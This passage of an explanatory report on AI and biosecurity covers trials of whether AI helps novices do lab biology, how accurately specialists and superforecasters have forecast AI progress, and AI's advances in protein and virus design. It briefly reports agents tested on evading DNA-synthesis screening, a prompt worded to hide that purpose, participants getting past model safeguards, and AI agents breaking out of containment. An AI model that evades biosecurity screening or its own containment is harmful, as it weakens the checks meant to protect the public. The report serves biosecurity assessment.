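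The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of AI users would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. For a repeat in 2030, the median forecast was 11% and the upper quartile was 15%.

### Similar models, with the work done on a computer

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI helped beginners a great deal. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems that can be solved at a computer, drawn from eight sets of test questions and tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several AI models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest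 tasks.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, and the virologists averaged 22%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Those comparisons with experts rest on very few people. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds did the long coding and design tasks, while ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests, including the VCT. Each of the ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most beginners lack. The time limits also differed, as experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few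 participants came across questions from two of the tests, neither of them the VCT, posted in full online. None of this seems enough to explain a fivefold difference on the VCT, but it is a reason not to take "novices beat virologists" too literally.

AI models often did better alone than novices did with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices must have rejected or garbled a lot of correct advice.

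AI did not help at all on one task, a long design problem in virology. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because much of its help lies in finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak. If their explanation is right, AI helps novices least when they already have good written sources.

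Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, though some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues also note that in Anthropic's own trials, AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this result contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

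The computer study and the Active Site trial both used mid-2025 models, including several of the same ones. The age of the models therefore cannot explain why AI helped a lot in the computer study but little in the Active Site trial. The difference must come from the tasks or the participants.

### Why AI users did no better in the laboratory

One possible explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge that AI could not supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists this lack as a significant barrier for non-experts and finds the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. Some reports from Active Site's participants fit this explanation. Participants with and without AI rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was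 helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The results by task fit less well with the idea that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. AI should therefore have been of little use in that task, but its users had their clearest lead there. They fell behind in assembling DNA, which involves a lot of planning at a desk.

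In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) instead attribute the result to bad advice from the AI models. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed AI users' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials, which takes no manual skill.

Of the 60 AI users who got this far, 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of those 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% success rate that the trial's original count implied. That count credited 56 people with requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options, with the correct ones among them.

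The 41% probably overestimates what everyone would have achieved with good advice. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Their count covers only the AI group, so it does not show whether people without AI made the same mistakes less often. Still, many of the failures in this task began with a planning error, before manual skill mattered.

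The trial also casts doubt on an earlier, bolder claim. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that AI models could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. Active Site's paid volunteers attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average and received a bonus for finishing the study, so they were motivated, though perhaps less than an attacker would be. If models often misdirected them on a simplified task with harmless materials, it is hard to believe that the same models could reliably guide someone through a much more difficult one.

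A third explanation is that beginners use AI badly. Forty per cent of Active Site's AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment may be the most useful thing to show a model. The computer study also supports this explanation, since the models often did better without the novices. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful at growing cells. If poor use is the explanation, the problem must be how people ask and what they do with the answer. That is harder to measure than the number of questions, and the participants had only four hours of training in it.

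Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that a trial measures a model's ability and its user's skill together. It may therefore understate what AI offers to people who have had longer to learn. Developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. He still thinks the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores.

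Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be elsewhere. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. The success rates of 5% and 7% therefore do not show how many beginners could make a virus on their own.

### Whether newer models would change the result

The AI models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. If bad advice and badly worded questions were large parts of the problem, a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit. But nobody has yet shown that the improved advice helps beginners do better in the lab.

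*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests how well models plan complete DNA-assembly experiments. The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Even with ten attempts at each task, it failed to solve 14 of the 50. Failed plans typically read as complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistake. Some plans failed because of incomplete documentation rather than wrong biology.

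The two findings are compatible because a model can avoid the errors that hindered Active Site's participants and still fail at longer plans under a strict marking scheme. But beginners are least able to handle a convincing plan with a hidden mistake, so better average advice may help them less than one would expect from the scores.

Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with 2026 models. Reflection AI has run a small planning trial with its own model Beam and another 2026 model, Kimi K3, but its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study, which took four people more than a year to set up and run. For now, the best laboratory evidence comes from the models of summer 2025, so the 5.2% doesn't measure what AI can do for a beginner today.

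### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. A beginner has so much to learn that even good advice may not be enough. Someone with a few years of training needs less help, can ask precise questions and can recognise a wrong answer. They argue that if AI makes anyone dangerous, it will first be people who already have most of the skills they need, so a trial of novices would detect the danger late.

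The benchmark on DNA assembly supports part of this. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten attempts. An experienced biologist could pick out the good plan from the ten, but a beginner would have to guess. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about tests such as the VCT. Experts write the questions in technical language, so a high score may be a better measure of how useful a model is to other experts than to novices.

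Novices matter because there are so many of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI raised the success rate at some task from 5% to 7% among 100,000 beginners and from 40% to 60% among 1,000 trained people. It would add 2,000 capable beginners and only 200 capable specialists, even though the specialists' success rate rose far more. Those 200 might still be the greater danger, because a trained person may be able to attempt things that no beginner could. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would want to do harm, and no laboratory trial can measure that.

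*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds an intermediate group, experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They already have laboratory skills and mainly lack the specialist information that a chatbot is good at supplying.

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's help with growing cells depended on participants' biology experience. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so experience varied too little for this to be more than a hint. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though he expects them to be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Active Site has suggested giving the same tasks to people at the level of PhD students, which would avoid the problem of defining success.

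## Do specialists underestimate AI as a rule?

Specialists underestimated AI on the virology test but overestimated it in the laboratory. Whether they lean one way in general is easier to judge from forecasts on many subjects that were recorded in advance and later scored, however they turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected much of this evidence. Its forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, and superforecasters were further off than specialists. But some well-known forecasts of what AI would do in real work were much too high.

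### Forecasts that researchers scored

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, scores their answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

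Four of the questions were about AI's test results. Three of these covered benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

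| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events rated at 25% happen about one time in four. Here all four happened, but they were not independent, since advances in the same family of language models probably produced them all. Unlike the virology survey, the tournament could also have shown that participants overestimated AI. For the first three tests, they forecast a score by a fixed date, and AI could have scored lower than they predicted.

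In climate technology, by contrast, participants overestimated progress. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among specialists and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual amount was 10,000.

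In both AI and climate, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may be due as much to general optimism about their own field as to insight into it.

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Each month, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 specialists in AI, economics, industry and policy answer new questions. Late in 2025, the institute asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median specialist predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon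 as the survey closed.

The forecast was too low, apparently by five years, but the advance was smaller than a jump from 14% to 33% suggests. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so specialists were expecting about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

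One of the panel's science questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Only 23% of the specialists, and 6% of the public, expected AI to have nearly mastered it by the end of 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

The median specialist also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups checked the proof and declared it correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

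The specialists' forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 does not rule out a result in 2026. If the yearly chance is constant, the forecast implies about 6% a year, or roughly 8% by November 2026. The result surprised the specialists, but only as much as any event with an 8% chance would. Their other scientific forecasts have not yet been resolved. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, with a quarter of them predicting 10% or less and another quarter 50% or more.

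Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI specialists somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Developments they predicted in six months took six to 18 months.

Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was slightly too fast overall, as events have moved at 70–90% of its pace.

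Todd also scored five of his own formal forecasts. Three fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. For example, he had expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his account the best score had already reached 53% at the end of 2025. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so his essay is weaker evidence than the tournament, although he would probably have left out the two misses if he had been trying to make himself look good.

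### Forecasts that expected too much

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, Hinton replied that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly fair, as he was much closer to the truth about reading scans than about the whole job. In several published studies, AI has matched radiologists at reading particular kinds of scan. But his advice was about whether to train radiologists, who also carry out procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

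Early hopes for AI-discovered drugs ran into a similar difficulty. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and a Japanese partner began a human trial of what they presented as the first drug designed by AI. Exscientia's chief executive suggested that AI could be creating all new drugs by the end of the decade. The partners abandoned the drug after its first trial.

Defenders of the approach can reply that most drugs fail in human trials however they are found, and that Exscientia reached a candidate in about a year instead of the usual four or five. The decade is also not over. Still, finding molecules faster does not shorten the trials that follow, to which the original forecast gave little weight. The panel's median forecast of 25% of sales by 2040 is far more cautious.

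Records of work inside AI companies offer a broader case against fast forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam, a technology writer, compares two estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. One extends METR's benchmark of programming tasks, which measures each task by how long a skilled person would need for it. The other uses records of real work at OpenAI and Google, from which Naam estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, and the *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

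Some of this gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. Someone who already knows the software can work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmer METR uses for comparison. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave AI's performance on real work behind the benchmark by a factor of three or four. A fixed gap would also only delay AI's progress on real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, its performance on real work would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months.

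Naam argues that the gap is growing instead. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete rose much more slowly than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. If so, the delay gets longer every month. But his evidence covers four months at one company, and staff may give harder work to better models, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved. Naam also reports contrary evidence. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, although two economists attribute much of it to higher spending.

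Todd and Naam disagree less than their titles suggest, and they can both be right. Todd shows that AI beat the typical forecast of test scores and sales, and Naam shows that it fell short of the most aggressive forecasts of real work. A biosecurity planner who relied on the typical specialist's date for a benchmark would probably have prepared too late. Treating the benchmark trend as a measure of practical ability would have led the planner to prepare too early.

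### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause is judging AI by outdated models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone, then tried it and were surprised that it could help with new research. This mistake leads people to underestimate AI because newer models are nearly always better.

Old forecasts can linger in the same way. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in December 2059. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi warns against reading such dates as current opinion, because many users never update their forecasts. By the week before the proof, the site's date had moved to about 2035, which was still about nine years too late, compared with 33 years for the earlier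 forecast.

Extending a trend in a straight line can mislead in either direction. Todd admits that he was slow to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. One way to model this is to suppose that the odds of a correct answer double at regular intervals:

score = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A score of 2% then becomes 4% after one doubling, 8% after two and 40% after five. Someone who saw the first two scores and added two points each time would predict about 12% after five doublings. Near the top of the scale, the same method overestimates. The sixth doubling takes the score from 40% to 57%. Someone who kept adding 17 points would predict more than 100% after three more doublings, when the model's real score would be about 91%.

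Forecasts also depend on which trend the forecaster extends. Progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. That was reasonable, but the new pace continued, so those forecasts underestimated progress. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found that neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions involved slow changes or rare events, which suit such a rule. Even so, forecasters who depart from the trend need a good reason.

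A third cause is that some specialists know their field but not AI. A mathematician knows why nobody has solved a problem in a century, which makes a quick solution hard to imagine. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, proved in his lifetime. OpenAI announced a proof of it in October 2026. This kind of knowledge leads specialists to predict AI advances too late when they assume that a machine will face the same obstacles as a person.

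People who know AI but not the field can instead overestimate AI, as Hinton did with radiology, because they see how quickly the software improves and overlook the rest of the job. But AI experts can underestimate it too. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem.

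When a question is vague or badly reported, people can count the same forecast as a success or a failure, but this doesn't consistently make specialists seem to underestimate or overestimate AI. The panel's question about Millennium problems required only substantial help from AI, so Alpöge's proof very plausibly qualifies. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its forecasters' median date was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude and released computer code instead of a journal paper, so that forecast may yet prove accurate. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the Clay institute has not decided whether to award its prize, because it wrote the rules before such a case could arise.

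The Forecasting Research Institute has also made a wording error. It asked its panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because a panelist could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose an answer and still think that answer is wrong. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

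The last cause, mistaking a test result for finished work, leads people to overestimate AI. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam thinks this is why they look so much better than office records. The same doubt applies to mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming. Wet-lab biology results cannot be checked instantly in this way.

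But people can overcorrect for this. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering FrontierMath problems, whose solutions people already know, and finding something new. Partly for that reason, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Hundreds of results followed within about a year of his joining the panel.

### Whether specialists do worse than generalists

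Specialists underestimated AI's test scores less than generalists did, which suggests that expertise itself did not cause the underestimates. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave the actual results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. On the panel, the two groups usually agree, but the institute finds that specialists tend to expect more progress where they differ. The public expects less progress than either group.

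Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, so neither group has a general advantage. The clearest case in which superforecasters came closer was the laboratory trial of novices, where specialists overestimated AI.

Most of the specialists in these comparisons study AI, its economics or its regulation. Few work in a field that AI is entering, such as virology, though Grey and Segerie had those specialists in mind. No comparable panel has scored mathematicians or biologists against generalists on many questions about AI in their own subject. The evidence that such specialists are especially slow consists of the virology survey, in which generalists were also late, and remarks like Keating's.

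In one forecast, superforecasters were judging AI in their own specialism. The question was when AI would beat superforecasters' 2024 results on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI predicts events. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, earlier than the panel's specialists (2030) or the public (2033).

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them explained the date by saying the test favoured AI, because it includes many questions on weather, sport and finance and gives AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the quoted comments support it. These forecasters' knowledge of their own work helped them see that AI could pass the test without being able to replace them.

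The specialists' better record of forecasting AI's scores on MATH and MMLU is little reason to prefer their estimates of the risk from an engineered disease. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion.

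### Which forecasts people remember

People are more likely to repeat the story of a specialist who said "not for decades" shortly before AI succeeded than of one who was right to within a year. This can make an unbiased group of forecasters look biased. Suppose that of 1,000 wrong forecasts, half predicted progress that was too slow and half predicted progress that was too fast. If people retell one in ten of the slow forecasts and one in a hundred of the fast ones, AI will have beaten the forecast in 50 of the 55 they retell.

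In 2023, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research if people used it properly (AI Beat, 2026). In March 2026, he told a conference that current models were ready for serious use and saved more time than they wasted, according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own forum. That is a weaker claim than "trustworthy co-author", but this specialist's forecast about AI in his own field was close.

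Correct forecasts can mislead if someone picks them out afterwards, because when enough people guess, somebody will name the right week. Zvi credits Matt Schwartz, who won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt by betting in December 2024 that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. Another writer, in a story posted in July 2026, dated the proof to 21 November, which was right to within a day. But in the same story, Gödel's theorem, which was proved in 1931, falls the following February.

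Some people who underestimated AI also forget that they did. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which people respond to each new achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it, although they had doubted it themselves. He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have seen AI agents that broke out of containment, or solved Millennium problems, as a reason to panic. Forgetting such doubts would make underestimation seem less common than it was. But people remember overestimates too. Sceptics of AI retell Hinton's remark about radiologists, which is as famous as any forecast that underestimated AI.

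The tournament and the panel avoid much of this problem because the institute chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Some of the problem remains because the institute still had to decide what to ask, and many of the AI questions scored so far are about tests. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.

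## How fast AI is advancing in biology, and what slows it

In biology, AI has advanced quickly in work done at a computer, such as designing proteins, and more slowly in work that requires growing, testing or measuring living material. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described progress in the months before April 2026 as "steady, incremental". Teran added a note on "step-changes" because Anthropic and OpenAI had just released stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of a set of biological data problems that a panel of specialists had failed to solve. However, the most striking abilities in the note were in cybersecurity.

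The number of AI tools for biology has also grown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, so the yearly rate nearly doubled. The count includes good and bad tools alike, so it is a poor measure of what they can do. Laboratory-tested results are better evidence, provided it is clear how much of the work people did.

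### Agents that plan and run laboratory work

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming. Agents had to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, write code for a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of fluid between containers, and get a sequence past synthesis screening. The last task tests how well the screening resists evasion by AI.

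For comparison, the researchers paid biologists $200 for each task they finished. Each had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming experience. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and worked for 175 hours in total. The table gives average scores for the experts and five of the eight AI models.

| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
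|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 100% |

The scores include partial credit. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at least half of the DNA-design tasks, so its 100% score covers only the ones it attempted. On the screening task, GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused every time, although the researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. The best model that attempted it scored 78%, compared with 22% for the experts.

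These comparisons probably overstate how well AI does relative to biologists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, but the test required them to write a program, and several lost marks through coding errors. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that biologists can't do these tasks, though the benchmark is still good evidence that agents can.

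It is also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, already scored 96% on the DNA-design task, which left later models almost no room to improve. The agents did worst on the screening task, for which they had no published method to follow. AI also does much worse on longer plans, as GPT-6 Astra's low score on complete cloning protocols showed.

Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task with real DNA, using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. A person gave the model a commercial kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface, and the materials' positions and concentrations. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. When the code failed to run, the person gave the model the error message, and it fixed the code on the next try. All three runs produced DNA with the expected sequence.

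The robot inserted DNA that came with the kit as a sample for checking that the procedure works. The experiment therefore showed that a model could direct a robot through a reliable procedure, but it did not test whether the model could devise one. The model did better here than in simulation, probably because someone ran its code until the errors stopped. In simulation, it did not always check its work thoroughly.

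OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, ran a much larger study. Teran reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, using the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones. The companies said that this cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The same budget would then buy about two-thirds more protein, which is valuable but doesn't let anyone make something they couldn't make before.

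The problem also suited automation because cost and yield are numbers, so software can compare thousands of versions of a process without human judgement. The experts Teran interviewed said that remotely operated laboratories can automate particular workflows but can't handle the range of tasks that a human researcher can. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a two-armed robot that grew cells under the direction of AI agents about as well as people do by hand, but this is also only one kind of work. The 36,000 experiments show how fast AI can search when a laboratory is already set up for the question, but people still have to set it up.

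### Designing proteins and whole viruses

AI tools have quickly become better at designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. With the best tools available, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and half worked by 2025, according to an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks by Jason Kaelber, who uses AI tools to engineer biological molecules.

The success rate of designs rose 500-fold in three years, from one in a thousand to one in two, doubling about every four months. It can double only once more, so further progress will have to come on harder problems, where most designs still fail. The rise has already changed who can do this work. At one success in a thousand, a person working for a year would make little progress, according to Kaelber, while at one in two a small team can make real progress cheaply.

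Specialised tools account for most of this progress. Teran describes a new version of one leading tool, released as open-source software in December 2025, that runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that previously required several separate models. General models have also begun to design proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that Claude designed new binding proteins on its own and that laboratory tests confirmed they worked. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs failed and how difficult the targets were.

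Kaelber thinks that slowing development of the leading chatbots would do little to prevent biological threats, because the important design tools are smaller models that cost far less to build. He is probably right about the design step, but Teran reports that coding agents can now run such tools for a researcher. A general model can therefore be dangerous or useful even if it can't design proteins well itself.

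Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA, to design whole virus genomes. They started from a small virus that infects bacteria and cannot infect people. According to Stewart's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, the model generated 700,000 versions, and the scientists picked the most promising to make as real DNA. Sixteen of the resulting viruses worked.

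Kaelber puts the success rate at about 5%, which implies that the team tried around 300 designs, or fewer than one in 2,000 of the proposals. The 5% therefore reflects both the model and the scientists' selection. He also notes that every design that worked was at least 92% identical to a known virus, and that turning the designs into viruses took a lot of work by hand. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* also describes the viruses as more than 90% similar to existing ones. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the study shows that AI can help design complete viral genomes, but not that it can design a pandemic virus.

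The study drew most of its attention in August 2026, when the journal *Science* published it and outlets including Ars Technica covered it (*Large genome models used to design new viruses*, 2026). A genomics executive called it "biology's Wright Brothers moment", according to Contrary Research, while a paper in the same issue warned that the means to govern such work safely did not exist. But the team had posted its findings in September 2025, so the headlines and alarm in August 2026 were about what AI could do roughly a year earlier.

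*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, assessed the same field six months before the team posted its findings. It considered three tasks: designing molecules such as proteins and toxins, modifying existing pathogens to make them more harmful, and designing a virus from scratch. According to a University of Cambridge summary, the committee thought current or near-term tools could do the first, but did not conclude that they could do the other two.

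Since then, AI has written complete genomes that produce working viruses. These fall between the committee's second and third problems, because the model wrote every letter of the genome but stayed close to a known virus. That may be a limit of the model, or it may be because the scientists asked for variations on a template. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

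The bigger change may be in modifying known viruses. Kaelber says AI tools already beat experts at some of the design tasks involved, which puts those tasks within reach of moderately skilled people. His example is a company that used AI to redesign the outer coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry a treatment to an organ it could not previously reach. The redesigned virus worked in mice after months of development. The company's aim was to treat disease, and its virus cannot reproduce, so the result is only an analogy for misuse. A dangerous virus would also have to keep its ability to spread, which the company's virus did not need.

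### Why experiments still set the pace

AI speeds up a biology project mainly by reducing the number of experiments it needs. A rough formula separates the two things that matter:

time to a working design = number of rounds × time per round

Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one week of design and seven weeks of making and testing. Instant design would cut the project from 80 weeks to 70. Designs good enough to succeed after two rounds would cut it to 16 weeks, even if each round still took a week to design. Protein design improved in this second way, by reducing the number of rounds needed. Cells and animals grow no faster than before, so once a project needs only a few rounds, the time each round takes limits how much shorter the project can get.

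Teran calls data a critical bottleneck for better designs. Models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle cases unlike their training data. Teran cites a November 2025 comparison in which general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity, although further training might close that gap. Most laboratories also choose what data to collect based on their own questions, not on what a model would need.

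Companies are trying to fix this with private data. A drug company has agreed to let one developer train models on its records, and another developer credits unpublished data for large gains in drug design. If the best data stay private, open-weight tools may fall behind. That would make misuse harder, but outsiders would also know less about what the best tools can do.

The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that existing data may contain far more than anyone has extracted from them. This is plausible for facts scattered across specialities, since a model can combine more of the literature than any person has read, but less so for the unmeasured quantities a model would need to predict how an altered virus behaves in a living body. Smith also points out that AI companies are buying biological data, and robotic laboratories to generate more of it, so the data shortage may ease.

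More money would not solve every measurement problem. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, explains that biologists want measurements of a cell to be fast, broad and harmless, but can get only two of the three at once. They can make three or four proteins glow and watch them in a living cell, or they can break the cell open, read the activity of some 20,000 genes and wait several days for the results. Researchers can't see what a broken-open cell would have done next, so they piece together a sequence of events from different cells.

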